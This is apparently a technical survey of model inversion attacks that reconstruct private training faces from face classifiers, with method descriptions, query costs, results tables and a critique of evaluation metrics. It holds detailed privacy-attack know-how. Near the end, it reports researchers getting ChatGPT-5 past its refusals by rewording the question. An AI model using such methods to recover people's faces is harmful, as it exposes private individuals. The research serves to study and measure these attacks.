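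With StyleGAN, VMI learns a separate distribution of $z$ for each layer and averages the penalties across layers. It uses $z$ rather than $w$ because the distribution of $w$ has no formula. After the search, the penalties were generally largest in the early layers, so the attack had mostly changed the inputs to the layers that affect identity.

Wang and colleagues tested three values of $\gamma$ against a ResNet-34 trained on CelebA. For $q$, they used either a bell curve or a *normalising flow*, a network that transforms a bell curve into a more complicated shape. The diversity score measures how much of the variation among a person's real photographs the reconstructions cover.

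| Generator and $q$ | $\gamma$ | Accuracy | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, flow | 0 | 33% | 0.19 | 58 |
| | 0.001 | 37% | 0.34 | 41 |
| | 0.1 | 13% | 0.41 | 41 |
| StyleGAN, bell curve | 0 | 57% | 0.60 | 17 |
| | 0.001 | 56% | 0.61 | 16 |
| | 0.1 | 23% | 0.70 | 13 |
| StyleGAN, flow | 0 | 58% | 0.54 | 17 |
| | 0.001 | 55% | 0.56 | 17 |
| | 0.1 | 39% | 0.59 | 21 |

A small penalty clearly improved diversity and FID for DCGAN, an older and weaker generator, without lowering accuracy. It made almost no difference for StyleGAN. The large penalty always raised diversity and lowered accuracy, by up to 34 points, and it even worsened FID for StyleGAN with a flow. The penalty seems to add little when the generator is good, except when the attacker wants varied images of a person.

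All the StyleGAN versions did far better than GMI, which reached 7% in Wang and colleagues' tests. On chest X-rays, VMI reached 69% and GMI 28%. VMI did less well in *MIBench*, where it reached only 17% on 100 people from CelebA at low resolution and took 5,910 seconds per person, compared with 124 for PPA.

### Searching inside the generator

IF-GMI, the attack that Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, describe, allows even more freedom than W+. It changes the features that pass from one block of the generator to the next:

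1. The attacker searches W for a vector that lowers the class loss, as PPA does.
2. The attacker runs this vector through the first block and keeps the resulting features, $f^0$.
3. The search then adjusts both the features and the vector $w$, and the remaining blocks turn them into an image for the target classifier.
4. The improved features go through the next block, and the search repeats there.

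At each stage, the features must stay within a fixed distance of where they started:

$$\lVert f - f^0 \rVert_1 \le r$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. If three features change by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.8. The limit $r$ is large because there are thousands of features. It starts at 1,000 and grows to 4,000 over the stages. Like clipping, this rule doesn't use a discriminator, but it measures distance from the search's earlier result rather than from the average face.

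To see where the extra freedom helps, Qiu and colleagues searched the output of just one generator block at a time, in attacks on a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, with FFHQ as the public data.

| Features searched after $w$ | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.3% | 46.5 |
| block 1 | 76.6% | 44.6 |
| block 2 | 79.5% | 44.4 |
| block 3 | 82.5% | 45.4 |
| block 4 | 83.3% | 46.2 |
| block 5 | 83.2% | 47.6 |
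| block 6 | 83.0% | 50.9 |
| block 7 | 82.9% | 57.0 |
| three blocks in turn | 84.6% | 43.0 |

Accuracy stops rising after the fourth block, while the images keep getting less realistic. Later blocks have more numbers to adjust and fewer blocks after them to turn the result into a coherent face. The last of these settings is already closer to a search over pixels. The standard version of IF-GMI, which searches three blocks in turn, gave both the best accuracy and the best FID.

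The limit on movement contributed almost nothing. In a separate ablation, accuracy was 94.7% with it and 94.5% without, and the FID was 37.5 either way. This difference is too small to support Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that the limit is necessary. The short search may already have kept the features close to their starting values. It ran for 25 steps per stage at a learning rate of 0.005, so each number could move by only about 0.13.

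IF-GMI improved on PPA most when the public and private images differed most. With a generator trained on FFHQ, accuracy against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub rose from 96% to 98%. With MetFaces, the art collection, it rose from 63% to 95%, although the FID worsened from 63 to 68.

*MIBench*, which has the same first author, reports more mixed results. All three attacks in this table use a StyleGAN generator but no discriminator, and they target ResNet-152 classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels.

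| Public and private images | MIRROR | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, FaceScrub | 35% | 91% | 82% |
| FFHQ, CelebA | 37% | 94% | 99% |
| MetFaces, CelebA | 10% | 46% | 93% |

IF-GMI kept its advantage with MetFaces but did worse than PPA on FaceScrub with FFHQ. MIRROR's tight clipping may explain part of its low accuracy, especially with MetFaces, where it keeps the search close to the average painted face. The attacks also differ in their class losses, so the table does not isolate the effect of the restraint. The attacks scored closer together in the user study that favoured PPA over PLG-MI, where participants picked 56% of PPA's images, 49% of MIRROR's and 42% of IF-GMI's.

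### A realistic picture of the wrong person

The discriminator's score, the clipping rule, the divergence penalty and the limit on features don't depend on the chosen class, so a perfectly realistic face of any person can fully satisfy them. GMI's control faces, for example, looked realistic but never matched the target person.

Adding a class loss does not fully solve this, because the target classifier can be wrong about a realistic face. Some of MIRROR's searches produced natural-looking faces of the wrong sex that the target scored highly. An and colleagues made this less common by switching off random neurons in the target during the search, but some wrong faces remained. *Plug & Play Attacks* points out that an attacker might notice a distorted image, but can hardly tell a realistic wrong face from a right one without knowing what the person looks like.

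An and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't search the latent space. They took the CelebA photograph that the target classifier scored highest for the chosen person. The people under attack were not in CelebA, so this was a real photograph of someone else, and no realism term could penalize it. In most cases, such photographs still did better than the earlier attacks, including GMI. When people compared them with MIRROR's reconstructions, 31% thought the stranger's photograph looked more like the person under attack.

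## Running the search, with gradients or without

In a complete attack, the attacker has to choose which latent vectors to start from, keep the gradient search from exploiting quirks of the classifier, and decide which results to trust. PPA has an explicit step for each of these.

### One search from start to finish

In its standard attack on a FaceScrub classifier, PPA uses a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and proceeds as follows, according to *Plug & Play Attacks*:

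1. The attacker draws 2,000 random latent vectors and generates an image from each. The target classifier scores every image and its mirror image, and the attacker averages the two scores. For each person, the attacker keeps the 200 vectors with the highest averages.
2. The attacker adjusts each of the 200 vectors for 50 steps, following the gradient of the Poincaré loss. At every step, the image first goes through a random crop that keeps 90% to 100% of its area.
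3. The attacker cuts 100 random patches from each finished image, each covering 50% to 90% of its area, and averages the target's scores for the patches. The 50 images with the highest averages are the result.

The initial selection helps avoid poor starting points. Fifty small steps can change a face only by a limited amount, so a search that starts from a face of the wrong age or sex may never reach the right one. The attacker can reuse the same 2,000 images for every person. For CelebA classifiers, which have 1,000 classes, PPA draws 5,000 images.

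The random crops guard against images that score highly only because of the exact position of their pixels. With a random crop $t$, the search minimises an average loss,

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_t\left[L\big(C(t(G(w)))\big)\right]$$

where $C$ now stands for the target's full output. A pattern that works only at one position stops working when the crop shifts it, so it does little to lower the average. A beard still looks like a beard after a small shift.

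The final selection removes misleading images that survived the search. Suppose two images score 1.00. On five patches, one scores 0.99, 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96, an average of 0.98. The other scores 0.99, 0.10, 0.85, 0.02 and 0.04, an average of 0.40, so the attacker discards it. *Plug & Play Attacks* shows three bad reconstructions, made with deliberately poor settings, that the target scored close to 1.0. Their average scores fell to nearly 0 under random transformations. The patches need to be a harder test than the crops used in the search, because the search has already fitted the image to those crops.

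MIRROR runs several searches for one person, finds the largest group of results that share at least two of their top five classes, and returns the highest-scoring image in that group. An and colleagues chose this rule because they noticed that the classes ranked just below the target vary more among failed searches than among successful ones.

PPA's ablation removed or changed one part at a time, in attacks on a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub.

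| Version of PPA | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94.0% |
| No random crops during the search | 92.5% |
| Random choice of the 200 starting vectors | 90.3% |
| Images resized to 299 pixels instead of 224 | 88.7% |
| No fixed crop to the centre of the image | 84.5% |
| No final selection | 80.5% |
| Images resized to 168 pixels | 81.0% |
| Discriminator loss added | 79.4% |

The random crops contributed only 1.5 points, and the initial selection less than 4. Matching the framing and size of the target's training images mattered more. Adding a discriminator lowered accuracy by almost 15 points and improved the FID only from 46.3 to 45.6, a much worse trade-off than An and colleagues found when they tested GMI's discriminator.

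The final selection made a large difference to the pass rate, although it doesn't improve any individual image. About 161 of the 200 finished images for a person pass the evaluation classifier, compared with about 47 of the 50 that the selection keeps. About 114 of the 150 discarded images, or 76%, would therefore have passed too. The selection is still useful because the attacker doesn't have the evaluation classifier and can't otherwise tell which images are good.

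### One image or a distribution of images

PPA gets variety by running 200 separate searches. KED-MI and VMI instead search for a distribution of latent vectors, from which the attacker can draw any number of images.

In KED-MI, the search adjusts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each latent number. It starts from a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and at each step draws several random vectors $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve and tries

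$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

If one latent number has a mean $\mu$ of 0.5 and a spread $\sigma$ of 0.2, a draw $\epsilon$ gives the value $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, so draws of 1 and −1.5 give 0.7 and 0.2. The search averages the loss over the draws, and the gradient passes through this formula to both $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

This change more than doubled accuracy in Chen and colleagues' ablation, even without the fitted generator, probably because averaging favours a whole region of latent space where the classifier identifies the right person over an isolated vector with a high score. If so, averaging serves much the same purpose as PPA's random crops, but it varies the latent vector instead of the image.

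The class loss gives no reason to keep the spread, however. Suppose the loss for one latent number is $(z-a)^2$, so that $a$ is the best value. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - a)^2\right] = (\mu - a)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is lowest when the spread is zero. With VMI's penalty at weight $\gamma$ added, the best spread satisfies $\sigma^2 = \gamma/(2+\gamma)$. That is a spread of 0.22 for a weight of 0.1, and 0.02 for a weight of 0.001. The $\sigma^2$ that provides variety also adds to the class loss, which helps to explain why the larger penalty lowered accuracy in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

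In Chen and colleagues' experiments, KED-MI's images of one person still differed in pose, expression and hair after 1,500 steps, so the spread evidently had not fallen to zero.

The shape of the distribution also matters. Using a normalising flow instead of a bell curve raised VMI's accuracy from 17% to 33% against a VGG network trained on CelebA, but lowered the diversity score from 0.61 to 0.46. Accuracy rose from 52% to 90% against a classifier built on ArcFace, a specialised face recogniser, while diversity fell from 0.60 to 0.50. These tests covered only 20 people, and the error margins on accuracy reached 18 points.

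A learned distribution does not necessarily give more variety than many separate searches. *Plug & Play Attacks* compared PPA with the bell-curve version of VMI on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, using the same StyleGAN2 for both. PPA reached 88% accuracy and VMI 62%. PPA also produced images similar to 21% of each person's private photographs, while VMI did so for 5%. Fitting VMI's distribution for one person took 35 minutes with a bell curve and two hours with a flow, while PPA took five minutes. PPA came out ahead on all three measures, although Wang and colleagues might have tuned VMI better.

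### When the attacker sees only scores

Without access to the weights, an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one latent number at a time and measuring how the score changes. StyleGAN has 512 latent numbers, so at two queries for each, one step would take 1,024 queries, and 50 steps from a single start would take about 51,000. Estimating a gradient over pixels would take far more queries, but black-box attacks mostly use the scores in other ways.

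MIRROR's black-box version uses a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of latent vectors by selection, mixing and random change. The first generation consists of the random vectors that the target scores highest for the chosen person. To make each new vector, the algorithm picks two parents at random, favouring those with high scores, and copies each latent number from one parent or the other. The probability of copying from parent 1 is

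$$\frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the parents' scores. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the child gets about three quarters of its numbers from parent 1. Small random changes follow, and then the same clipping as in the white-box version. The best vector of each generation survives unchanged, so the top score can't fall. The comparison between candidates' scores takes the place of the gradient.

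An and colleagues ran the white-box and black-box versions of MIRROR against six face recognisers. The black-box images looked nearly as natural, with NIQE scores of 3.6 to 3.8 compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for the white-box images. But in a second classifier's feature space, the white-box images were 2% to 20% closer to the right person in all six cases. Losing the gradient therefore reduced likeness more than realism, as one would expect when both versions share a generator and a clipping rule.

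They also uploaded photographs of eight people to two commercial face-recognition services and inverted the resulting classifiers. Both services assigned every reconstruction to the right person, but a second classifier ranked the right person first for only three of the eight for each service.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, train a program to propose good latent vectors. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. Their attack, RLB-MI, gives the agent a random latent vector $s$, and the agent answers with another latent vector $a$. The new vector is a blend of the two:

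$$s' = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)a$$

The reward rises with the target's score for the chosen person. With $p_c(s')$ as the score for the image made from $s'$, it is

$$R = 2\log p_c(s') + 2\log p_c(a) + 8\log \max\left(\varepsilon,\; p_c(s') - \max_{j \neq c} p_j(s')\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. The last term rewards a clear lead over every other person. If $s'$ and $a$ give the same image, with a score of 0.6 for the chosen person and 0.3 for the runner-up, the reward is −11.7. With scores of 0.9 and 0.05 it is −1.7. The agent never learns which way to move from a gradient of the target. It learns from thousands of rewards which latent vectors tend to do well.

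The blending weight $\alpha$ also controls how much the images vary. At 0, the agent's answer completely replaces the starting vector, and the agent concentrates on a single high-scoring face. At 0.97, much more of the random start remains, so the images vary more but the attack is less accurate. Han and colleagues used 0 in their main experiments and trained for 40,000 rounds. Attack accuracy on one CelebA classifier was 79% with Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm that encourages exploration, and 38% with an older algorithm.

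Longer training did not always help. For a classifier of 50 people, accuracy peaked at 25,000 rounds and then fell, which Han and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An agent can exploit the quirks of one classifier even without access to its gradient.

Other attacks change the space as well as the search. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) replaces the GAN with a much simpler model, which describes each face as a mixture of *eigenfaces*, the main patterns of variation in a public set of face images. The attack assumes that the system returns only a similarity score between a submitted image and an enrolled person, and it adjusts the mixture to raise that score.

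### When the attacker sees only labels

A label gives less information than a score because it usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. It changes only where the search crosses the boundary between two classes. As *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains, label-only attacks therefore have to locate the boundary by making small changes to the input, and they use the changes in label to estimate a direction for the search.

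BREP-MI, short for Boundary-Repelling Model Inversion, starts from a latent vector whose image already gets the chosen label. It moves away from the boundary where the label changes, on the assumption that images far from it should be more typical of the person. To find a direction, it samples points on a sphere around the vector and checks their labels. Suppose the latent vector has just two numbers, and the points above, below and to the right keep the label while the point to the left loses it. The boundary is probably on the left, so the search moves right. If every point keeps the label, the samples give no direction, and the search repeats with a larger sphere.

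BREP-MI's weakness is that it can't start until random sampling finds a face that the classifier labels as the target person. Han and colleagues point out that this may take any number of queries, and for some people may never happen. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later ran 20,000 generated faces through a classifier of 8,631 people in *From Head to Tail*. For 66% of those people, none of the faces got their label, so BREP-MI would have needed more samples to start on any of them.

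LOKT (label-only via knowledge transfer) runs the search on a substitute classifier instead of the target. It trains a GAN whose discriminator also predicts which private person an image shows, using the labels the target returns as training data. The attacker can compute gradients for the networks trained this way, so the search can use any of the white-box methods. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) therefore describes LOKT as turning a label-only attack into a white-box one.

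A substitute should also reduce the number of queries needed to attack many people. BREP-MI has to sample new spheres for each person, at every step. If a sphere takes 30 points and a search takes 500 steps, attacking one person requires 15,000 queries, not counting those used to find a start. LOKT uses its queries to train a substitute that covers every class, which can then be searched without further queries. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that LOKT beat earlier label-only attacks by more than 15% on several benchmarks. But the substitute can misclassify images that the target classifies correctly, and a search with gradients will lead to images that score well because of those mistakes.

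### How far black-box attacks trail white-box ones

Han and colleagues ran attacks with all three kinds of access against the same CelebA classifiers, at 64 by 64 pixels. In the last row, the public images come from FFHQ instead of CelebA.

| Target | GMI (white-box) | KED-MI (white-box) | MIRROR (scores) | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 19% | 70% | 41% | 66% | 58% |
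| ResNet-152 | 30% | 77% | 57% | 80% | 73% |
| Face.evoLVe | 25% | 74% | 53% | 79% | 72% |
| Face.evoLVe, FFHQ | 10% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 41% |

RLB-MI matched or beat KED-MI in three of the four rows, and BREP-MI came close using only labels. Gradients can do more than KED-MI's results suggest, because KED-MI used cross-entropy, and white-box attacks with better class losses and generators have since scored above 90% on similar classifiers. MIRROR did poorly partly because Han and colleagues gave it the same GAN as the other attacks, although its search was designed for StyleGAN.

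The cost in queries is another matter. Li and colleagues note that commercial services charge $0.001 or more per call, so 100,000 queries for one person would cost at least $100, and a provider could easily notice a long series of similar faces. Their attack, SMILE, tries to use far fewer:

1. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target and records the scores.
2. The attacker takes a face recogniser trained on other people and retrains its last layers to imitate those scores.
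3. A white-box search on this substitute produces a starting vector for each chosen person.
4. The attacker refines the vector with 1,000 further queries to the real target, using a search that needs no gradients.

The main difficulty is that most people receive few or none of the generated faces, while a few people receive a great many. SMILE therefore counts how often each person appears among the target's top ten classes and gives a face less weight if its top class is common:

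$$\text{weight} = \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,n+1}}$$

where $n$ is the count. A face whose top class appears once gets a weight of 0.53, and one whose top class appears 20 times gets 0.11. In one test, a substitute trained by plain imitation recognised 5% of the private photographs. With this weighting and SMILE's other changes, it recognised 22%. That is still a poor classifier, but it only has to supply starting points for the refinement on the real target.

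Li and colleagues count the following queries. For PPA, which runs on the attacker's own computer, a query is one pass through the classifier.

| Attack | Access | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | white-box | 24,000 | 195,000 | 995,000 |
| MIRROR | scores | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1,100,000 |
| RLB-MI | scores | 80,000 | 800,000 | 4,000,000 |
| SMILE | scores | 3,500 | 12,500 | 52,500 |

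RLB-MI's query figure may be twice as high as necessary. It allows for two queries per round, one for the blended vector and one for the agent's output, but these are the same vector when $\alpha$ is 0. Half the figure, 40,000 queries, would still be more than ten times SMILE's total for one person.

They then compared accuracy on six publicly available face recognisers, whose training sets contain between 2,622 and 10,575 people. These are harder tests than Han and colleagues' classifiers of 1,000 people, and the public and private images come from different collections. Each attack ran with a generator trained on CelebA and with another trained on FFHQ, and each range spans the two results. SMILE's substitute uses the InceptionV1 architecture in every test.

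| Target (private data) | PPA (white-box) | MIRROR (white-box) | SMILE | RLB-MI | MIRROR (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (VGGFace) | 98–100% | 82–94% | 71–81% | 67–71% | 59% |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation (VGGFace) | 98–100% | 78–88% | 63–64% | 61–71% | 57–61% |
| ResNet-50 (VGGFace2) | 98–100% | 63–82% | 44–69% | 43–63% | 24–45% |
| InceptionV1 (VGGFace2) | 94–100% | 51–82% | 41–90% | 41–71% | 27–55% |
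| InceptionV1 (CASIA) | 78–86% | 57–78% | 46–59% | 16–53% | 29–47% |
| SphereFace (CASIA) | 57–59% | 61–73% | 39–48% | 0–16% | 16–22% |

With the same public images, SMILE scored 10 to 56 points lower than PPA. The gap between SMILE and RLB-MI was often small, but Li and colleagues found that some of RLB-MI's successes were badly distorted images that the evaluation classifier still scored highly. Judging by the percentages, each test seems to have covered only 49 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

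SMILE trails PPA partly because of its small budget. Its results improved when Li and colleagues increased the initial sample from 2,500 faces to 10,000, and again when they doubled the number of refinement steps. PPA had both gradients and almost seven times as many passes through the classifier, so the comparison does not isolate how much the gradient helps. MIRROR allows a cleaner comparison because, by Li and colleagues' count, its white-box and black-box versions both use 120,000 queries for one person. The white-box version was ahead on all six classifiers, by 20 to 51 points.

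*PPO-MI* (2025) keeps the reinforcement-learning approach but uses a different learning algorithm and adds momentum to the moves through latent space, to reduce the number of queries needed. *DiffMI* (2025), which is a different attack from Diff-MI, searches the latent codes of a diffusion model. Its best black-box version, which made fine-grained changes to the codes, was only slightly less accurate than the white-box version but needed more queries. Two coarser search methods produced no successful reconstructions.

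## How success is measured, and how the measures mislead

The distorted images among RLB-MI's successes cast doubt on every attack accuracy reported so far, because the evaluation classifier can assign a reconstruction to the chosen person even when it doesn't look like them. One recent study concludes that published figures greatly overstate what attacks reveal, while another concludes that they understate it.

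### What the standard measures compute

Earlier studies had mostly judged reconstructions by eye, so Zhang and colleagues introduced four numerical measures along with GMI. The simplest is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which compares a reconstruction with one photograph pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

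PSNR is mainly useful when the attacker starts from a damaged photograph, because the result can then be compared with the original. It gives a low score to a good likeness that is slightly shifted or turned. In the test with blurred photographs and a VGG16 target, GMI had a PSNR of 22.0 and the GAN alone had 20.8, but their attack accuracies were 43% and 6%.

Attack accuracy measures identity instead. For $N$ reconstructions $x_i$ of chosen classes $c_i$, and an evaluation classifier $E$,

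$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[E(x_i) = c_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the top class is the chosen one and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues insist on a second classifier because a search can fit meaningless features to the target, which would then accept every result. The second classifier must also recognise ordinary photographs of the same people well.

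The other two measures use the features that the evaluation classifier computes just before its final scores. If $e(x)$ is the feature vector of an image and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the private photographs of the chosen person,

$$d_{\text{feature}} = \Big\lVert e(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e(x_j) \Big\rVert, \qquad d_{\text{nearest}} = \min_j \lVert e(x) - e(x_j) \rVert$$

*Feature distance* compares the reconstruction with the average of the photographs, and *nearest-neighbour distance* compares it with the closest one. Suppose a person has two photographs, with features (0, 0) and (4, 0). A reconstruction at (2, 0) has a feature distance of 0, although it is 2 away from both photographs. A reconstruction at (4, 0.5) has a feature distance of 2.1 but is only 0.5 from a real photograph, so it may reveal more about that photograph.

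The results for GMI's VGG16 target show how such distances can mislead. The GAN generates the control faces without using the target classifier.

| Images | Feature distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 2,256 | 2,398 | 0% |
| Control faces | 2,425 | 2,369 | 0% |
| GMI | 2,012 | 2,099 | 28% |

GMI's images are the closest by both measures, but the patterns from pixel search, which are not faces, have a smaller feature distance than the realistic control faces. So a modest drop in feature distance does not necessarily mean a better likeness. Some later studies take the features from FaceNet instead. This avoids relying on the evaluation classifier but can change the ranking, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' comparison of class losses.

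FID compares two whole sets of images. It treats the features of each set as a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features spread and vary together:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_p \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_p - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_p)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for reconstructions and private images, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the private images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the reconstructions have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

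FID measures how realistic and varied the images are, but not whether each one shows the right person. If someone shuffled the names on a set of perfect reconstructions, attack accuracy would fall to almost nothing and the FID would stay the same.

A less common measure, the *knowledge extraction score*, reverses the usual test. Researchers train a new classifier on the reconstructions alone and test it on the target classifier's real training images. A high score shows that the reconstructions contain information that separates the classes, though a person may not be able to see it.

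### Why a second classifier may share the target's mistakes

An evaluation classifier usually has a different architecture from the target classifier, but it is trained on the same photographs to distinguish the same people. A pattern that leads the target to assign an image to the wrong person may therefore lead the evaluation classifier to make the same error.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, connect this problem to research on adversarial examples. They use "Type II" for the familiar kind, in which small changes to an image fool a classifier. In a Type I example, the image changes so much that people no longer see the original class, but the classifier still assigns it to that class. The unrecognisable images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved in 2014 are Type I.

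A false positive in model inversion fits the same description. If $T$ is the target, $E$ the evaluation classifier and $H$ an ideal human observer, then for a reconstruction $x$ of person $c$,

$$T(x) = c, \qquad E(x) = c, \qquad H(x) \neq c$$

The search makes $T(x) = c$ likely by construction. Adversarial examples often fool networks they were not made for, especially those trained on similar data for the same task. This *transferability* would explain why $E(x) = c$ as well.

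Another, simpler cause of false positives is that the evaluation classifier has to pick one of the private people, even if the face is a poor likeness of all of them. Suppose a reconstruction has the right sex, hair colour and face shape but the wrong eyes and nose. It may still be closer to the chosen person than to any of the other 529 people in FaceScrub, so the classifier picks the right name even though someone who knows the person would say it is somebody else.

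### Asking a general-purpose model instead

Ho and colleagues sought a judgement from outside this shared task by using a *multimodal language model*, which takes images as well as text. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each reconstruction beside four randomly chosen photographs of the person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same individual. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and accessories such as glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Each question cost under $0.0003, so judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

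They applied this test to 26 setups, each combining an attack, a target classifier, and public and private images. This selection covers all five attacks in the study. "Accuracy" is the usual attack accuracy, and the last column is the share that Gemini accepted.

| Attack | Target (private data) | Public images | Accuracy | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | ResNet-18 (FaceScrub) | FFHQ | 91% | 28% |
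| PPA | MaxViT (FaceScrub) | FFHQ | 79% | 30% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18 (FaceScrub) | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18 (FaceScrub) | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16 (CelebA) | CelebA | 99% | 74% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16 (CelebA) | FFHQ | 89% | 49% |
| LOMMA | VGG16 (CelebA) | CelebA | 90% | 81% |
| LOMMA | VGG16 (CelebA) | FFHQ | 63% | 56% |
| KED-MI | VGG16 (CelebA) | CelebA | 73% | 69% |

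The gap between attack accuracy and the share of reconstructions Gemini accepts is largest for the high-resolution attacks on FaceScrub. For PPA against a ResNet-18, the rate falls from 91.4% to 28.4%, while for PLG-MI with CelebA as the public data it falls only from 98.7% to 73.7%. The two tests also rank some targets differently. PPA has lower attack accuracy against MaxViT (a network partly based on transformers) than against ResNet-18, but Gemini accepted slightly more of the reconstructions from MaxViT.

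For PPA on the ResNet-18, the figures break down as follows. Out of 1,000 reconstructions:

- Gemini accepted 284, and the evaluation classifier assigned 94.6% of those, or 269, to the right person.
- Gemini rejected 716, and the evaluation classifier assigned 90.1% of those, or 645, to the right person.

The classifier accepted 914 of the 1,000 images, which gives the 91.4% attack accuracy. Gemini judged 269 of those to be matches and 645 not to be. That match rate of 29% is hardly higher than the 28% among all 1,000 images, so knowing that an image passed the usual test barely helps predict whether it would pass the new one.

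Similar acceptance rates can hide the same problem. For KED-MI, the evaluation classifier accepted 73% of the images and Gemini accepted 69%. But the classifier accepted 75% of the images that Gemini accepted and 70% of those that Gemini rejected. Their verdicts matched on 61% of the images, close to the 59% expected if the verdicts were independent.

The evaluation classifier also wrongly rejects some successful reconstructions, particularly when the public images differ in style from the private ones. In the LOMMA setup with FFHQ, it rejected 36% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted.

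### What the control shows

Ho and colleagues tested whether the false positives came from the search or from an evaluation classifier that accepts any face. They took as many ordinary faces from FFHQ as there were non-matching reconstructions and gave each a random name from FaceScrub. The evaluation classifier assigned the random name to only 0.9% of these faces, whereas it assigned the target's name to about 90% of PPA's non-matching reconstructions. For classifiers trained on CelebA, the rate for ordinary faces was zero.

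The search evidently changes an image in a way that makes a second classifier accept it. Ho and colleagues conclude that the false positives are Type I adversarial examples, but the control doesn't rule out that these images partly resemble the chosen person. A failed reconstruction may still have the right sex, age and hair colour, which a random stranger often won't. A stricter control would use real photographs of strangers to whom the target classifier gives a high score for the chosen person. An and colleagues collected such photographs for MIRROR, and most of them did better than the earlier attacks, though no search had altered them.

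IF-GMI made its largest gain over PPA with the MetFaces generator, which produces art portraits, but Gemini accepted almost none of the resulting images. Many of the rejected images are probably poor likenesses. However, Gemini's instructions allowed for differences in lighting and hairstyle, not painting style, so it may also have rejected some faces with the right features.

### How reliable is Gemini as a judge?

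On real photographs, Gemini recognised about 95% of matching pairs. It wrongly accepted 4% of non-matching pairs from FaceScrub and 8% from CelebA.

Reconstructions are harder to judge, so Ho and colleagues also compared Gemini with people. They took 30 images from each of ten setups, had four people judge every image, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people accepted, but also 23% of those that people rejected. These percentages imply that people accepted 62 images and rejected 153. In a separate comparison with human judgements, Gemini accepted 15% of the images that people rejected, while the usual evaluation classifiers accepted 44%.

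Gemini matches human judgement more closely than the evaluation classifiers do, but it wrongly accepts reconstructions more often than photographs. It was never trained to distinguish the private people from one another, so these errors are less likely to be due to transferability from the target. Partial likeness could explain them, which would support the simpler explanation of false positives.

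If Gemini's error rates on the 215 images held for every attack, they could correct its totals. Let $p$ be the share that people would accept. For PPA on the ResNet-18,

$$0.952\,p + 0.229\,(1 - p) = 0.284$$

which gives a $p$ of about 8%. But the same correction for IF-GMI with MetFaces gives a negative share, because Gemini accepted only 1.6% of all those images. Its error rate must therefore vary between attacks, and 8% is not a safe estimate.

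The test gave similar totals when repeated with variations. Choosing different reference photographs changed PPA's score by less than half a point, using five photographs instead of two changed it by about two points, and rewording the question changed it by about three. The answers are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

Comparisons between attacks can mislead when their images differ in size. The attacks on CelebA classifiers produce images of 64 by 64 pixels, and Gemini accepted far more of these than of PPA's sharper images. The smaller images may be better likenesses, but a small, blurred face also has fewer details that could reveal a mismatch.

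A commercial model may also refuse the task. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity. It then refused at most about 2%, and accepted 95% of matching pairs and 6% of non-matching ones.

### What people say about the same faces

An earlier version of the same study used human judges instead of Gemini, with 400 participants for each setup. For each question, participants saw one reconstruction beside four real photographs and had up to 60 seconds to say whether it showed the same person. A FaceScrub setup had 4,240 questions, eight for each person in the dataset.

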